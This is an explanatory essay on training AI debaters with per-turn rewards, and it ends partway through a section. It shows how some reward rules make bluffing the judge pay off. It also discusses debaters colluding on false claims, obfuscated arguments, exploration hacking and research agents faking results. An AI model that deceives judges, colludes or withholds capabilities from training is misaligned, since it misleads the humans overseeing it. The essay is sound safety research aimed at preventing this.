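# Rewarding AI debaters turn by turn: short-sighted persuasion, delayed refutations and the loss of zero-sum incentives

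## Debate, the final verdict and the argument that honesty wins

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to give true answers to questions that their human supervisors cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue in turns, a weaker judge (a person, or an AI model standing in for one) reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI, in *AI safety via debate*, because ordinary human feedback requires people to be able to judge the result. A person who cannot program a robot to do a backflip can still tell a good backflip from a bad one, but nobody can judge a proof thousands of pages long in the same way.

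The safety argument for debate concerns a game in which the judge rewards one winner at the end. Trainers have practical reasons to reward debaters after each turn instead, but this may change the debaters' incentives.

### The game

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each debater tries to maximise its probability of winning. Usually one neural network plays both sides and improves by competing against itself. This technique, called self-play, produced superhuman programs for Go and chess. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

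The standard example from Irving and colleagues is a question about where to go on holiday. Debater A says Alaska. Debater B says Bali, which is warmer, and the judge is inclined to agree. A replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. This reply is a refutation, an argument that shows the judge why an earlier argument fails. B refutes it in turn by saying that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has no argument left that would change the judge's mind.

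The debaters follow one line of argument through an enormous tree of possible arguments, rather than listing everything relevant to the choice. The hope is that with strong players, one line is good evidence about the whole tree. An amateur who could not choose a good move in a professional game of Go can still count the score at the end and see who won.

### Why honesty should win

Suppose A gives a false answer. Any case for it must contain a flaw. B wins only if A loses, so B gains by finding the flaw and pointing it out. The judge then has to assess only the disputed step, not A's whole case. If A defends that step with another falsehood, B attacks the new falsehood, and the dispute keeps narrowing until it reaches something the judge can check. If A's answer is true, any attack on it must contain an error, which A can point out. Against a competent opponent, then, lying loses, and the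 best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues summarize this argument as the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that only experiment can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

Their example of counting prime numbers shows the mechanism most clearly. Say A claims that there are 80,000 primes below one million (the true count is 78,498). The judge cannot count them, but the rules require A to also state how many lie below 500,000, which fixes A's figure for the upper half by subtraction. If the total is false, the figure for at least one half is false too, and B names that half. A must then split it, B names the false part, and so on. After about twenty halvings the two sides disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. If A had given the true total at the start, B would have had no winning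 reply at any stage.

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, generalizes this argument. Let H be a judge that quickly computes a yes or a no. In a debate of two statements on a question q, A can win exactly when some statement x makes H output yes for every reply y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". A judge that only checks a proof it is given can settle the problems in the class NP. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most theorists believe is much larger. This is an analogy, and Irving and colleagues do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later made the analogy more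 precise with protocols in which the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited.

The 2018 experiment was much more modest. The judge was an image classifier that saw only four or six pixels of a handwritten digit. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. With six pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time after a debate. With four, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. The lying debater had to name its false digit in advance, and without that commitment six-pixel accuracy after a debate was only 74.4%. The debaters were search programs that simulated thousands of possible continuations through to the last pixel and used the judge's verdict at that point, so they were about as farsighted as players can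 be. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about what a pixel showed, which left them much less room for dishonesty than debaters have in language.

### What the argument takes for granted

The step in which B "gains by finding the flaw" needs a zero-sum game, one in which a player's gain equals the other's loss. Payoffs that add up to a fixed total have the same effect. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for instance, sample their judge eight times per debate; if six votes go to one debater, it receives 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. One might prefer to reward both debaters whenever both are honest. Irving and colleagues considered this and saw a trap: nobody has a definition of honesty to check the debaters against, so the pair could collude on statements that sound consistent and are false. (How strictly zero-sum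 the payoffs must be is a matter of later dispute.)

The debate must also have enough turns. In the holiday debate, Bali wins if the judge decides after two statements, but Alaska wins if the judge decides after three. By the final statement, further argument should no longer change the judge's view. If that view still swings with every statement at the end, the method is not working. Irving and colleagues suggest checking for this by asking the judge's opinion at several points. They meant those opinions as a diagnostic, and the 2018 game does not reward debaters for them.

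The debaters must be able to find the refutations. Self-play helps because it gives a system an opponent of equal strength, but a flaw may still be too hard for either to find. A dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument, which both sides know is wrong somewhere, although neither can locate the error with any feasible amount of computing. This problem doesn't arise in counting primes, because there is a mechanical procedure for finding the false half, but most questions that people care about have no such procedure.

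Finally, the judge must recognise a good refutation. People tend to rate arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, and a true refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Occasional judging errors may also do more damage than expected. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models debaters who have to learn the truth from a judge's verdicts alone. It shows that for every constant d above 1, there are problems on which the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes under a faultless judge, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge errs k times. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each guess, k wrong labels add about k mistakes, plus smaller terms. This is a worst-case result about specially constructed problems, so it doesn't predict how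 a language model will fare, but it gives reason to doubt that a debater will be nearly always right just because the judge training it is.

### What training has to achieve

All of this describes good play, but a developer needs to know that a particular trained system plays well. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out what it would take to show that. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. The setting here is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results.

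The sketch rests on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, meaning that neither debater could do much better by switching to any other way of playing.
2. At any such equilibrium the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because debates and retraining continue after deployment.
4. The setting tolerates that many errors, since no small number of bad actions could cause a disaster.

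The 2018 argument concerns the second claim. The first claim requires debate rules with an honest equilibrium that debaters with realistic computing power can reach, and training that takes them there. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain winning strategies so that training never reinforces them. They had in mind a protocol that addresses obfuscated arguments, published soon afterwards in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In this protocol, one AI breaks its case into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. Even so, Buhl and colleagues judge that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

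The second claim is about one particular game. Changing the payoffs may change the equilibria, and if it does, a proof about the original game doesn't apply to the trained system. A trainer who alters the reward to speed up learning may therefore make the first claim more likely to hold but no longer be able to rely on the second.

Lechner and colleagues object that earlier theory mostly ignores learning, even though a winning strategy can exist without training ever finding it. They construct cases in which debaters who oppose each other cannot learn the truth at all, while debaters who cooperate learn it after a constant number of mistakes. OpenAI had already acknowledged in *AI safety via debate* (2018), the web announcement of the original paper, that self-play came with no theoretical guarantee. Results in practice have since been better than that might suggest. Kenton and colleagues,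 at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model by self-play on mathematics problems, using debates of two or three turns and a weaker judge that did not change during training. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% for a version without an opposing critic, and it stayed near its peak while the other version's declined.

### One verdict for many turns

A final-verdict reward is a single reward that the debaters receive after the last turn, based on the judge's decision on the whole transcript. Suppose debater A speaks three times in a six-turn debate, opening well, then blundering, then recovering to win. The win rewards all three turns, including the blunder. Had A lost, training would have discouraged the good opening along with the blunder. In the three-turn debates of Kenton and colleagues, the first speaker's rebuttal receives the same reward as its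 opening solution. Averaging over many debates will separate good turns from bad, since blunders occur more often in defeats, but this can take a great many debates.

Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it is far older than language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on it from January 2024 to July 2026. AI agents that browse the web or write software now take from ten to more than a hundred turns before they succeed or fail, and one wrong move on turn three can lead to the same penalty for dozens of correct moves after it. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) distinguishes methods that score the whole run, and so give every turn the same number as its training signal, from turn-level methods, which compute a separate number for each turn.

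*TRACE* (2026) notes that schemes for finer feedback often need an extra trained model to estimate how well things are going, labels for every step, or many sampled continuations. Debate seems to offer a simpler source of feedback, because a judge is already reading along. After each turn, the trainer can ask the judge how likely it is that A is right. That probability is the judge's credence, p. In the holiday debate, p might stand at 0.3 after B proposes Bali, jump to 0.9 when A brings up the passport, and fall to 0.2 when B mentions the expedited service. The corresponding probabilities for B are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.8. A per-turn reward is based on the judge's reaction to a single turn, so it would let A learn at once that the passport argument worked.

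It is less clear whether it *should* learn that, given what B said next. Irving and colleagues noted a related difficulty with a variant in which the judge scores each pair of statements separately. A statement in the middle of a debate may be much harder to judge than the whole debate, just as an amateur who can tell who won a game of Go cannot say which moves were mistakes. In the prime-counting debate, a judge who stops after the fifth halving has learned almost nothing about who is lying. Similarly, a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

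The harm from rewarding debaters before the debate ends depends partly on how far ahead they look. A myopic debater maximises only the reward for its current turn, while a farsighted debater maximises the sum of its rewards over the whole debate. Suppose one argument earns 5 points now and nothing next turn, and another earns 3 now and 4 next turn. The myopic debater chooses the first because it earns more now, and the farsighted debater chooses the second because it earns 7 in total.

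The discount factor, γ, describes the cases in between. It is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward one turn later; a reward two turns later is multiplied by γ², and so on. The second argument is then worth 3 + 4γ, so the debater prefers the quick 5 points when γ is below 0.5 and waits when it is above 0.5. For example, the second argument is worth 4 points at γ = 0.25 and 6 at γ = 0.75.

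If the only reward is for the final verdict and debates have a fixed length, the discount factor hardly affects which move is best. Seen from the first turn of a six-turn debate, γ = 0.9 shrinks a win worth 1 to about 0.59, but it does so for every possible opening, so the opening most likely to win is still the best one. This fails only at γ = 0, where the win has no value on any turn but the last, and a fully myopic debater has no reason to prefer one opening to another unless it is rewarded for the opening itself.

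## Ways to pay for a single turn, and which of them change the game

A trainer who wants to reward the opening itself must turn the judge's reaction into a number. There are three obvious rules for doing this. They look similar and encourage the same behaviour on the turn itself, but only one keeps the debaters' interests opposed over a whole debate.

### The three rules

Let p₀ be the judge's credence in A before the first turn, and pₜ the credence just after turn t. The debate has n turns, so pₙ is the final credence. The judge's credence in B is always 1 − pₜ.

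- A level payment gives the speaker the judge's credence in its side just after its turn: pₜ if A spoke, 1 − pₜ if B did.
- An own-turn gain payment gives the speaker the distance it moved the judge: pₜ − pₜ₋₁ if A spoke, pₜ₋₁ − pₜ if B did. The silent debater earns nothing and loses nothing.
- A net change payment rewards or charges both debaters on every turn, whoever spoke: A earns pₜ − pₜ₋₁ and B earns pₜ₋₁ − pₜ.

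In the holiday debate, A's passport argument raised p from 0.3 to 0.9, and B's reply lowered it to 0.2. With level payments, A earns 0.9 for its turn and B earns 0.8 for the reply. With own-turn gains, A earns 0.6 and B earns 0.7. With net changes, A earns 0.6 and then loses 0.7 when B replies, for a total of -0.1, while B's total is +0.1.

A fully myopic debater behaves the same way under all three rules. pₜ₋₁ is already fixed when A speaks, so the statement that gives the highest pₜ also gives the highest pₜ − pₜ₋₁. The choice of rule matters only for debaters that give some weight to later turns.

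*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trains a small language model to persuade another model in conversation, and rewards it after each turn for the change in the listener's belief. The level of belief would be a poor reward there, because it would credit the persuader for receptiveness it had not created. Similarly, a debater rewarded for the level can begin its turn with the judge at 0.9 in its favour, say something useless, and still receive about 0.9.

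### Why net changes add up to the final credence

Under net change payments, A's rewards over the whole debate are

(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁) = pₙ − p₀.

Every credence between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. B's total is p₀ − pₙ, and the two totals always add up to zero.

Neither debater can influence p₀, because the judge forms it before anyone speaks. If A is farsighted and maximises pₙ − p₀, it therefore maximises pₙ, and it has the same incentives as under a single reward equal to the final credence. If A swings the judge in the middle of the debate and B swings the judge back, A gains nothing. The debaters also can't increase their total reward by prolonging the exchange, since the total doesn't depend on the number of turns.

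This works only if the trainer records the judge's first credence before A states its answer. Otherwise, A's total is pₙ minus a credence that A has influenced, and A can raise the total by opening with an answer that sounds unlikely.

### When the judge only names a winner

A reward equal to the final credence may not be what the trainer intended. In Irving and colleagues' game, the reward depends only on who wins. If the judge picks the side that seems more likely to be right, A wins whether the final credence is 0.51 or 0.99.

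Suppose A can choose between two lines of argument in a debate where credence in A's side starts at 0.50. The safe line always ends at 0.60. The gamble ends at 0.95 seven times in ten and at 0.10 otherwise, which averages 0.695. If A is rewarded for net changes in credence, it does better with the gamble, because the average final credence is higher. If A is rewarded only for winning, it does better with the safe line, which always wins, while the gamble loses three debates in ten. Rewarding net changes therefore changes A's best play, even though the two debaters' rewards still add up to zero.

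Replacing the last credence with the verdict fixes this. Let v be 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. A's last reward becomes v − pₙ₋₁, and its total becomes v − p₀. The safe line now gives A 0.50 and the gamble gives it 0.20 on average, so A prefers the safe line, as it would under a final-verdict reward.

Some training set-ups don't need the remedy. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the final reward is already graded because it is a share of judge votes. If a trainer also used the vote share as p after every turn, the net changes would add up to that reward minus a constant. The remedy is also unnecessary when the judge picks A with probability pₙ, because the average verdict then equals the final credence.

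A trainer might keep the final-verdict reward and add the net changes as a learning aid. Without the remedy, A's total is v + pₙ − p₀, which rewards A partly for winning and partly for how convinced the judge is at the end. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* acknowledges this effect in its own design. Because the final belief differs between conversations, its belief rewards are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy, and they favour ending on a higher belief. The design limits this distortion by weighting the belief rewards and separately rewarding how the conversation ends.

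### Potential-based shaping

All this is a special case of an older result about reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which additions leave a learner's best policy, its rule for choosing actions, as it was. They attach a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s, and reward a move from state s to state s′ with

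F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. In a debate the state is the transcript so far, and A's potential is the judge's credence p. With γ = 1, the formula is the net change payment.

The cancellation also works with discounting. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁). Discounting multiplies the second by γ, so its −γΦ(s₁) cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that for tasks that end after n moves, the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Actions affect only the first of these terms, by changing where the run ends.

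Grześ gives an example in which the last term makes the learner prefer the wrong ending. One ending is worth 0 and another is worth 100, but the designer has given them potentials of 1,000 and 10. The learner prefers the worthless ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or roughly 0.1. His solution is to set the potential to zero wherever a run stops. In a debate, the last shaping payment then becomes 0 − pₙ₋₁, and together with the verdict it comes to v − pₙ₋₁. The previous remedy produced the same payment, so the two remedies are the same. Leaving out the last shaping payment, an idea from Grześ's earlier work, does not help, because A's total would still contain pₙ₋₁ and both debaters would compete over the judge's opinion one turn before the end.

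The guarantee also requires the γ in the formula to be the learner's own discount factor, so plain differences in credence qualify only when debaters do not discount. For a fully myopic debater, with γ = 0, the formula reduces to −Φ(s), which is the same whatever the debater says next, so this kind of shaping gives it no guidance. Plain differences do guide such a debater, but only towards whatever moves the judge most on that turn.

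The potential must also depend only on the state. A fixed judge meets this condition, but a judge that the trainer updates between debates may assign a new credence to the same transcript. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the original proofs do not cover that case. According to Grześ, potentials that change during learning are acceptable under fairly mild conditions.

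*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any addition of another form may produce a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task. Klassen (2016), a set of slides on that paper with the same title, illustrates this with a bicycle that loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction, a step forward and a step back together gain 1 point, so the bicycle scores more by going back and forth for ever than by arriving. A potential removes that gain by subtracting 3 points for each step back. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards its goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

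Own-turn gains have the same defect, except that in a debate the opponent does the riding back.

#### More than one player

The 1999 theorem covers a single learner, but Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that shaping also preserves a game's Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by switching strategy alone. When the other players' strategies are held constant, shaping shifts a player's total by the same amount whatever that player does, so its best reply stays the same. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove the result in both directions and allow each player its own potential. Debate needs separate potentials because A's is p and B's is 1 − p. The condition on endings still applies, because Grześ constructs a two-player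 game in which a large potential at one ending creates an equilibrium that the original game lacked.

Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the players learn. Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a game in which two players can take a safe 9 points or try for 10. They get the 10 if they choose the same action, but lose 10 if their choices differ. Without shaping, the players learned to coordinate in 72% of runs. A potential that favoured coordination raised this to 100%. One that favoured mismatched choices lowered it to 0%, but the players settled on the safe option, which was also an equilibrium of the original game.

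Devlin and Kudenko then gave players bonuses for entering certain states, with the largest bonus for a mismatch, and deducted nothing when they left. The players learned to mismatch, which is not an equilibrium of the original game. Level payments resemble these bonuses because they reward a debater for reaching a favourable state and never take that reward back.

In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff, so which one the players reach matters less than it does here. Equilibria with equal payoffs could still differ in how truthful the debaters are, though, and the theorems don't cover that difference.

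They also don't guarantee that the judge's credence will be a useful potential. Klassen notes that learning would be easiest if the potential equalled the value of each state under the best possible play. For A, that value is its chance of winning from that point if both sides argue as well as they can. After an unanswered bluff, the judge's credence may be far above that chance. Net change payments will still correct the error once the refutation arrives, so the best play stays the same, but the first reward A receives encourages the bluff.

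### A bluff that profits both sides

The converse theorem shows only that other rules may change best play in some game. We need an example to show whether own-turn gains do so in a debate, and a two-turn debate is enough.

The judge starts undecided, at p = 0.50. A can open with a bluff, a claim that persuades the judge for now but that B can refute. The bluff raises p to 0.80, and B's refutation cuts it to 0.20. Or A can open with a sound argument, which raises p only to 0.65, and B's best reply lowers it only to 0.60. The table shows each debater's total over the two turns.

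| | Bluff, then refutation | Sound argument, then reply |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's credence in A | 0.50 → 0.80 → 0.20 | 0.50 → 0.65 → 0.60 |
| Level payment | A 0.80, B 0.80 | A 0.65, B 0.40 |
| Own-turn gain | A 0.30, B 0.60 | A 0.15, B 0.05 |
| Net change | A −0.30, B +0.30 | A +0.10, B −0.10 |
| Net change, last value set to the verdict | A −0.50, B +0.50 | A +0.50, B −0.50 |

When debaters are rewarded for own-turn gains, A does better by bluffing, even if it foresees the refutation perfectly. It keeps the 0.30 it won on its own turn, and the loss on B's turn doesn't reduce its reward. B also does better, because it has far more to win back after a bluff. Both debaters get a higher reward when A bluffs, even though A loses the debate, so the game is no longer zero-sum. If A's answer is correct, the bluff also leaves the judge favoring the wrong answer, with a probability of 0.20 on A's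 answer instead of 0.60.

Level payments have the same effect here. A earns 0.80 for the bluff compared with 0.65 for the sound argument, and B earns 0.80 compared with 0.40.

Rewarding net change reverses A's preference. A loses 0.30 overall by bluffing and gains 0.10 by arguing soundly, so a farsighted A argues soundly. An impatient A, with a discount factor below about 0.27, would still bluff.

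The example does not depend on a lucky choice of numbers. Write G_A for everything that A gains on its own turns and G_B for everything that B gains on its own. The judge's overall movement towards A is what A gained minus what B won back:

G_A − G_B = pₙ − p₀, and therefore G_A = (pₙ − p₀) + G_B.

Under own-turn gains, A's total, G_A, is the net change in credence, which is what A should care about, plus everything B has gained. So for any given final credence, A earns more when B has gained more. The same holds for B, with the sign of the net change reversed. In the bluff line, A's 0.30 is its net loss of 0.30 plus B's gain of 0.60.

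A final-verdict reward gives the debaters a fixed sum to divide. With own-turn gains, which are negative when a turn backfires, the sum isn't fixed. If every turn moves the judge towards its speaker, the debaters' combined reward equals the judge's total movement in both directions, which is 0.90 in the bluff line and 0.20 in the sound one. Each swing adds to that total, so both debaters benefit from a judge who keeps changing sides.

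Longer debates make this worse. Suppose that in a six-turn debate the judge swings to 0.80 whenever A speaks and back to 0.20 whenever B does. B wins and earns 1.80, but A still earns 1.50, from 0.30 on its first turn and 0.60 on each of its other two. That is three times the 0.50 A would have earned if it had convinced the judge completely and B had never won anything back.

This comparison assumes that own-turn gains are the whole reward. If the trainer instead multiplies them by a weight w and adds them to the reward for the verdict, A earns 1.50w from the erratic defeat and 1 + 0.50w from the settled victory, so the defeat earns more only when w exceeds 1. With a small weight, winning still earns much more than losing, but when two lines of argument offer similar chances of victory, the reward favours the one with bigger swings.

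Similar rewards are used to train single agents. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) rewards an agent that asks questions for each rise in its belief in the correct answer, in addition to a reward for the outcome. It sets the per-turn reward to zero when the belief falls, so as not to penalise temporary losses of confidence. Rises and falls therefore no longer cancel, and an agent whose belief drops from 0.5 to 0.2 and then returns to 0.5 earns 0.3 for no net gain. With one agent and a known correct answer, this may be a reasonable tradeoff for encouraging exploration. In a debate, the opponent causes most of the falls, and ignoring them removes the conflict that the safety argument depends on.

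### Restoring the conflict

Trainers can make almost any pair of rewards zero-sum by subtracting each side's reward from the other's. OpenAI did something close to this when it trained a system to play the team video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes detailed rewards for events during play, with the enemy team's average reward subtracted from each character's reward. The designers modelled the rewards loosely on potential-based shaping but stated that its guarantees did not apply.

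With own-turn gains, subtracting B's total from A's gives G_A − G_B. This equals pₙ − p₀, so the result over the whole debate is the same as with net change rewards.

With level payments, the subtraction makes the game zero-sum but doesn't make the debaters compete over the final judgment, which the 2018 argument also requires. A's total becomes the sum of the judge's credences after every turn, minus a constant, so an early lead counts as much as a late one. Suppose one line of argument takes the judge's credence through 0.90, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.40, and another takes it through 0.60, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.60. After the subtraction, A earns 0.90 from the first and 0.40 from the second, although A loses the first debate and wins the second.

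The scale on which the trainer measures the judge's opinion also matters. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) rewards a chatbot for how much each exchange improves another model's guess about the user's type. One version uses the rise in the probability of the true type, and another uses the rise in its logarithm. In a debate, the first version is the net change payment. Under the second, a move from 0.50 to 0.80 in A's favor gives A 0.47 and B −0.92, so the gains and losses no longer cancel. With this version, the sum of the two sides' totals over a whole debate is highest when the judge finishes at 0.50, which gives both sides some reason to leave the judge undecided. Setting the last potential to zero and adding the verdict removes that shared interest too.

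*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* deliberately departs from zero-sum rewards by giving a debater 1 point for a refutation and taking 2 from the debater refuted.

The table below compares the rules with a final-verdict reward where the judge only names a winner. It assumes that the debaters are farsighted and do not discount future rewards, and that the judge stays the same throughout training.

| Rule | Is the game still zero-sum? | Is best play unchanged? |
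|---|---|---|
| Level payment | No. Both can earn more from the same bluff. | No. Credence counts even if the opponent later wins it back. |
| Level payment minus the opponent's | Yes | No. An early lead counts as much as a late one. |
| Own-turn gain | No. The combined total grows as the judge swings. | No. A refuted bluff can pay better than a sound argument. |
| Net change | Yes | Only if a higher final credence always means a better chance of winning. |
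| Net change, last value set to 0 or 1 | Yes | Yes |

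## Moves that win the turn and lose the debate

A bluff can often move a judge further than a sound argument, because a debater that isn't limited to true claims has more claims to choose from. In the two-turn example, the bluff raised the judge's credence in A by 0.30 and the sound argument raised it by 0.15. A myopic debater compares only these two numbers, so it bluffs, even if the trainer will deduct 0.60 from its reward on the next turn. It can do this without any intention to deceive, because training makes the better-rewarded statement more likely, and on the first turn that is the bluff.

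### How far ahead A must look

Net change payments do charge A for B's refutation, but the charge comes one turn later, so A multiplies it by its discount factor γ. A's two options are worth

- bluff: 0.30 − 0.60γ
- sound argument: 0.15 − 0.05γ

The bluff and the sound argument are worth the same when 0.55γ = 0.15, which gives γ = 3/11, or about 0.27. A bluffs when γ is below that value. At γ = 0.1, for example, the bluff is worth 0.24 and the sound argument is worth 0.145. At γ = 0.5, the bluff is worth nothing and the sound argument is worth 0.125.

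The threshold is the extra credence that the bluff wins immediately (0.15) divided by the extra credence that B's reply removes (0.55). A less convincing refutation therefore raises the threshold. If B could lower the judge's credence only to 0.40 instead of 0.20, A would bluff at any γ below 0.43, although the bluff would still lose the debate.

Delay has a similar effect. Suppose that in both lines B needs its first turn to lay the groundwork, so its reply moves the judge only on its second turn, three turns after A's opening. A then multiplies the loss by γ³, and the threshold rises to about 0.65. If the reply doesn't move the judge until B's third turn, the threshold is about 0.77. A debater with γ = 0.7 would therefore bluff if it expected the refutation on B's third turn, but argue soundly if it expected it sooner.

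Trainers can lower the threshold by replacing the last credence with the verdict. A's second reward is then −0.80 after the bluff and +0.35 after the sound argument, so A bluffs only when γ is below 3/23, or about 0.13. Trainers can remove the threshold by including γ in the reward, as Ng, Harada and Russell's formula requires. A then earns γp₁ − p₀ for its opening and v − p₁ after B's reply. Discounting the second reward by γ makes the total γv − p₀. The sound argument wins the debate and the bluff loses it, so A prefers the sound argument at any γ above 0.

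Level payments and own-turn gains have no such threshold, since under them A bluffs however patient it is.

### When the opponent misses the refutation

These figures assume that B always refutes the bluff. Suppose instead that B finds the refutation with probability q, and that otherwise the judge's credence stays at 0.80. Under net change rewards, the bluff is worth 0.30 − 0.60qγ on average, and A needs much more foresight before honesty earns more than bluffing.

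| How often B refutes the bluff | A bluffs when γ is below |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.27 |
| Three times in four | 0.38 |
| Half the time | 0.60 |
| One time in three | 1.00 |

If B refutes fewer than one bluff in three, even a fully farsighted A does better by bluffing. If B never refutes a bluff, rewarding the final verdict doesn't help, because the bluff and the sound argument both win every debate and the reward doesn't train A to choose one over the other.

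Self-play ought to raise q, since the refutation moves the judge by 0.60 on B's own turn, so even a myopic B is rewarded for finding it. But training can reinforce only the arguments that a model produces. If the refutation turns up once in 1,000 replies and the trainer samples eight replies to each bluff, more than 99% of bluffs go unrefuted. Buhl and colleagues accordingly list "exploration guarantees" among the things that debate still needs.

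In self-play, A and B share the same network weights, but the network may not be able to refute every lie it can invent, because inventing a plausible claim and finding the flaw in it are different skills.

Debaters can also lose a skill. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to point out lies because there are none to practise on. One of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. A trainer can sometimes prevent this by keeping a pool of opponents from earlier in training. The first version of AlphaGo, the Go program, used such a pool, but later versions did not. *My personal research agenda version 1* (2026) compares ways of replaying past opponents in debate training. Training against whichever past opponent was hardest for the current debater gave better and more stable results than training against an average of them.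 For language models, the storage needed for many old versions limits this approach.

Debaters rewarded for the final verdict can go through the same cycle, but A stops lying when B relearns the refutation, because A starts to lose. If A is myopic, the refutation doesn't affect its reward, so it keeps bluffing however often B exposes it.

### Choosing the most persuasive speech

Researchers can study short-sighted choices without training a model. In best-of-N selection, they have a model write N candidate speeches, score each one, and keep the best. If the score is the judge's immediate reaction, the debater behaves as if it were short-sighted.

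In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used this method with models that are now several generations old, chiefly GPT-4-Turbo. The debaters read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge could not see the story. Each debate lasted three rounds, with both sides speaking simultaneously in each. Debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified or unverified.

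Because the two sides spoke at the same time, a debater's candidate speeches could not be scored against the opponent's real speech for that round. Khan and colleagues used a placeholder instead: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." A copy of GPT-4-Turbo, prompted much like the judge, then read the transcript with each candidate and gave a probability that the debater's answer was correct. The debater used the candidate that received the highest probability.

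In the worked example, two speeches argue that a narrator distrusts a man who claims to come from another planet. The first scores 99.98% and the second 95.4%. Such high scores aren't surprising when the other side offers no argument. The selection is greedy, meaning it takes the best option for the current turn without looking ahead. It rewards answering what the opponent said earlier, but not preparing for what the opponent might say next.

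This selection helped the judge, although the argument so far suggests it would favour bluffs and mislead. With best-of-16 selection on both sides, a GPT-4-Turbo judge chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without any debate, and human judges did so 88% of the time, compared with 60%. Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection and revision. The more persuasive a debater was overall, the bigger its advantage when it argued for the correct answer, and debates between copies of the more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts.

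The same selection made the judge less accurate when there was no opponent. In a procedure called consultancy, a single AI argues for an assigned answer, which may be wrong, and the judge asks it questions. As Khan and colleagues selected more strongly for persuasiveness, consultants arguing for wrong answers improved more than those arguing for right ones. Part of this effect may come from a gullible judge, since Julian Michael says in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. He adds that the positive result for debate held up in later work with a better-calibrated judge.

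So greedy selection did not ruin these debates, and the set-up suggests why. The judge read the replies that the selector ignored, so a bluff that scored well in round one could still be exposed in rounds two and three. The honest side's speeches had also been through best-of-16 selection. The selector's scores for the wrong side's speeches fell from round to round, while its scores for the right side's rose. Verified quotations also made it harder to invent evidence. When Khan and colleagues removed them, accuracy fell because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily.

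The experiment also could not show whether debaters start giving better answers, which is mainly what a trainer using debate wants to know. Khan and colleagues assigned each debater its answer, so selection could change how well a debater argued but not which answer it gave. They measured the judge's accuracy.

Khan and colleagues' study of mistaken verdicts suggests that the honest debaters had room to improve. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates. In 67% of those cases the correct debater had chosen its quotations badly, and in 26% it had not responded adequately to its opponent (a debate could have both faults). Better foresight might have prevented some of these failures, but the researchers did not test that.

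### Scoring a proposal by the attacks it survives

In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment published an experiment that does take later turns into account. One AI, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem. A critic attacks it, and in some versions the proposer then writes a rebuttal. Finally, the judge answers yes or no to whether the solution is correct, and the score is the probability it gives to "yes".

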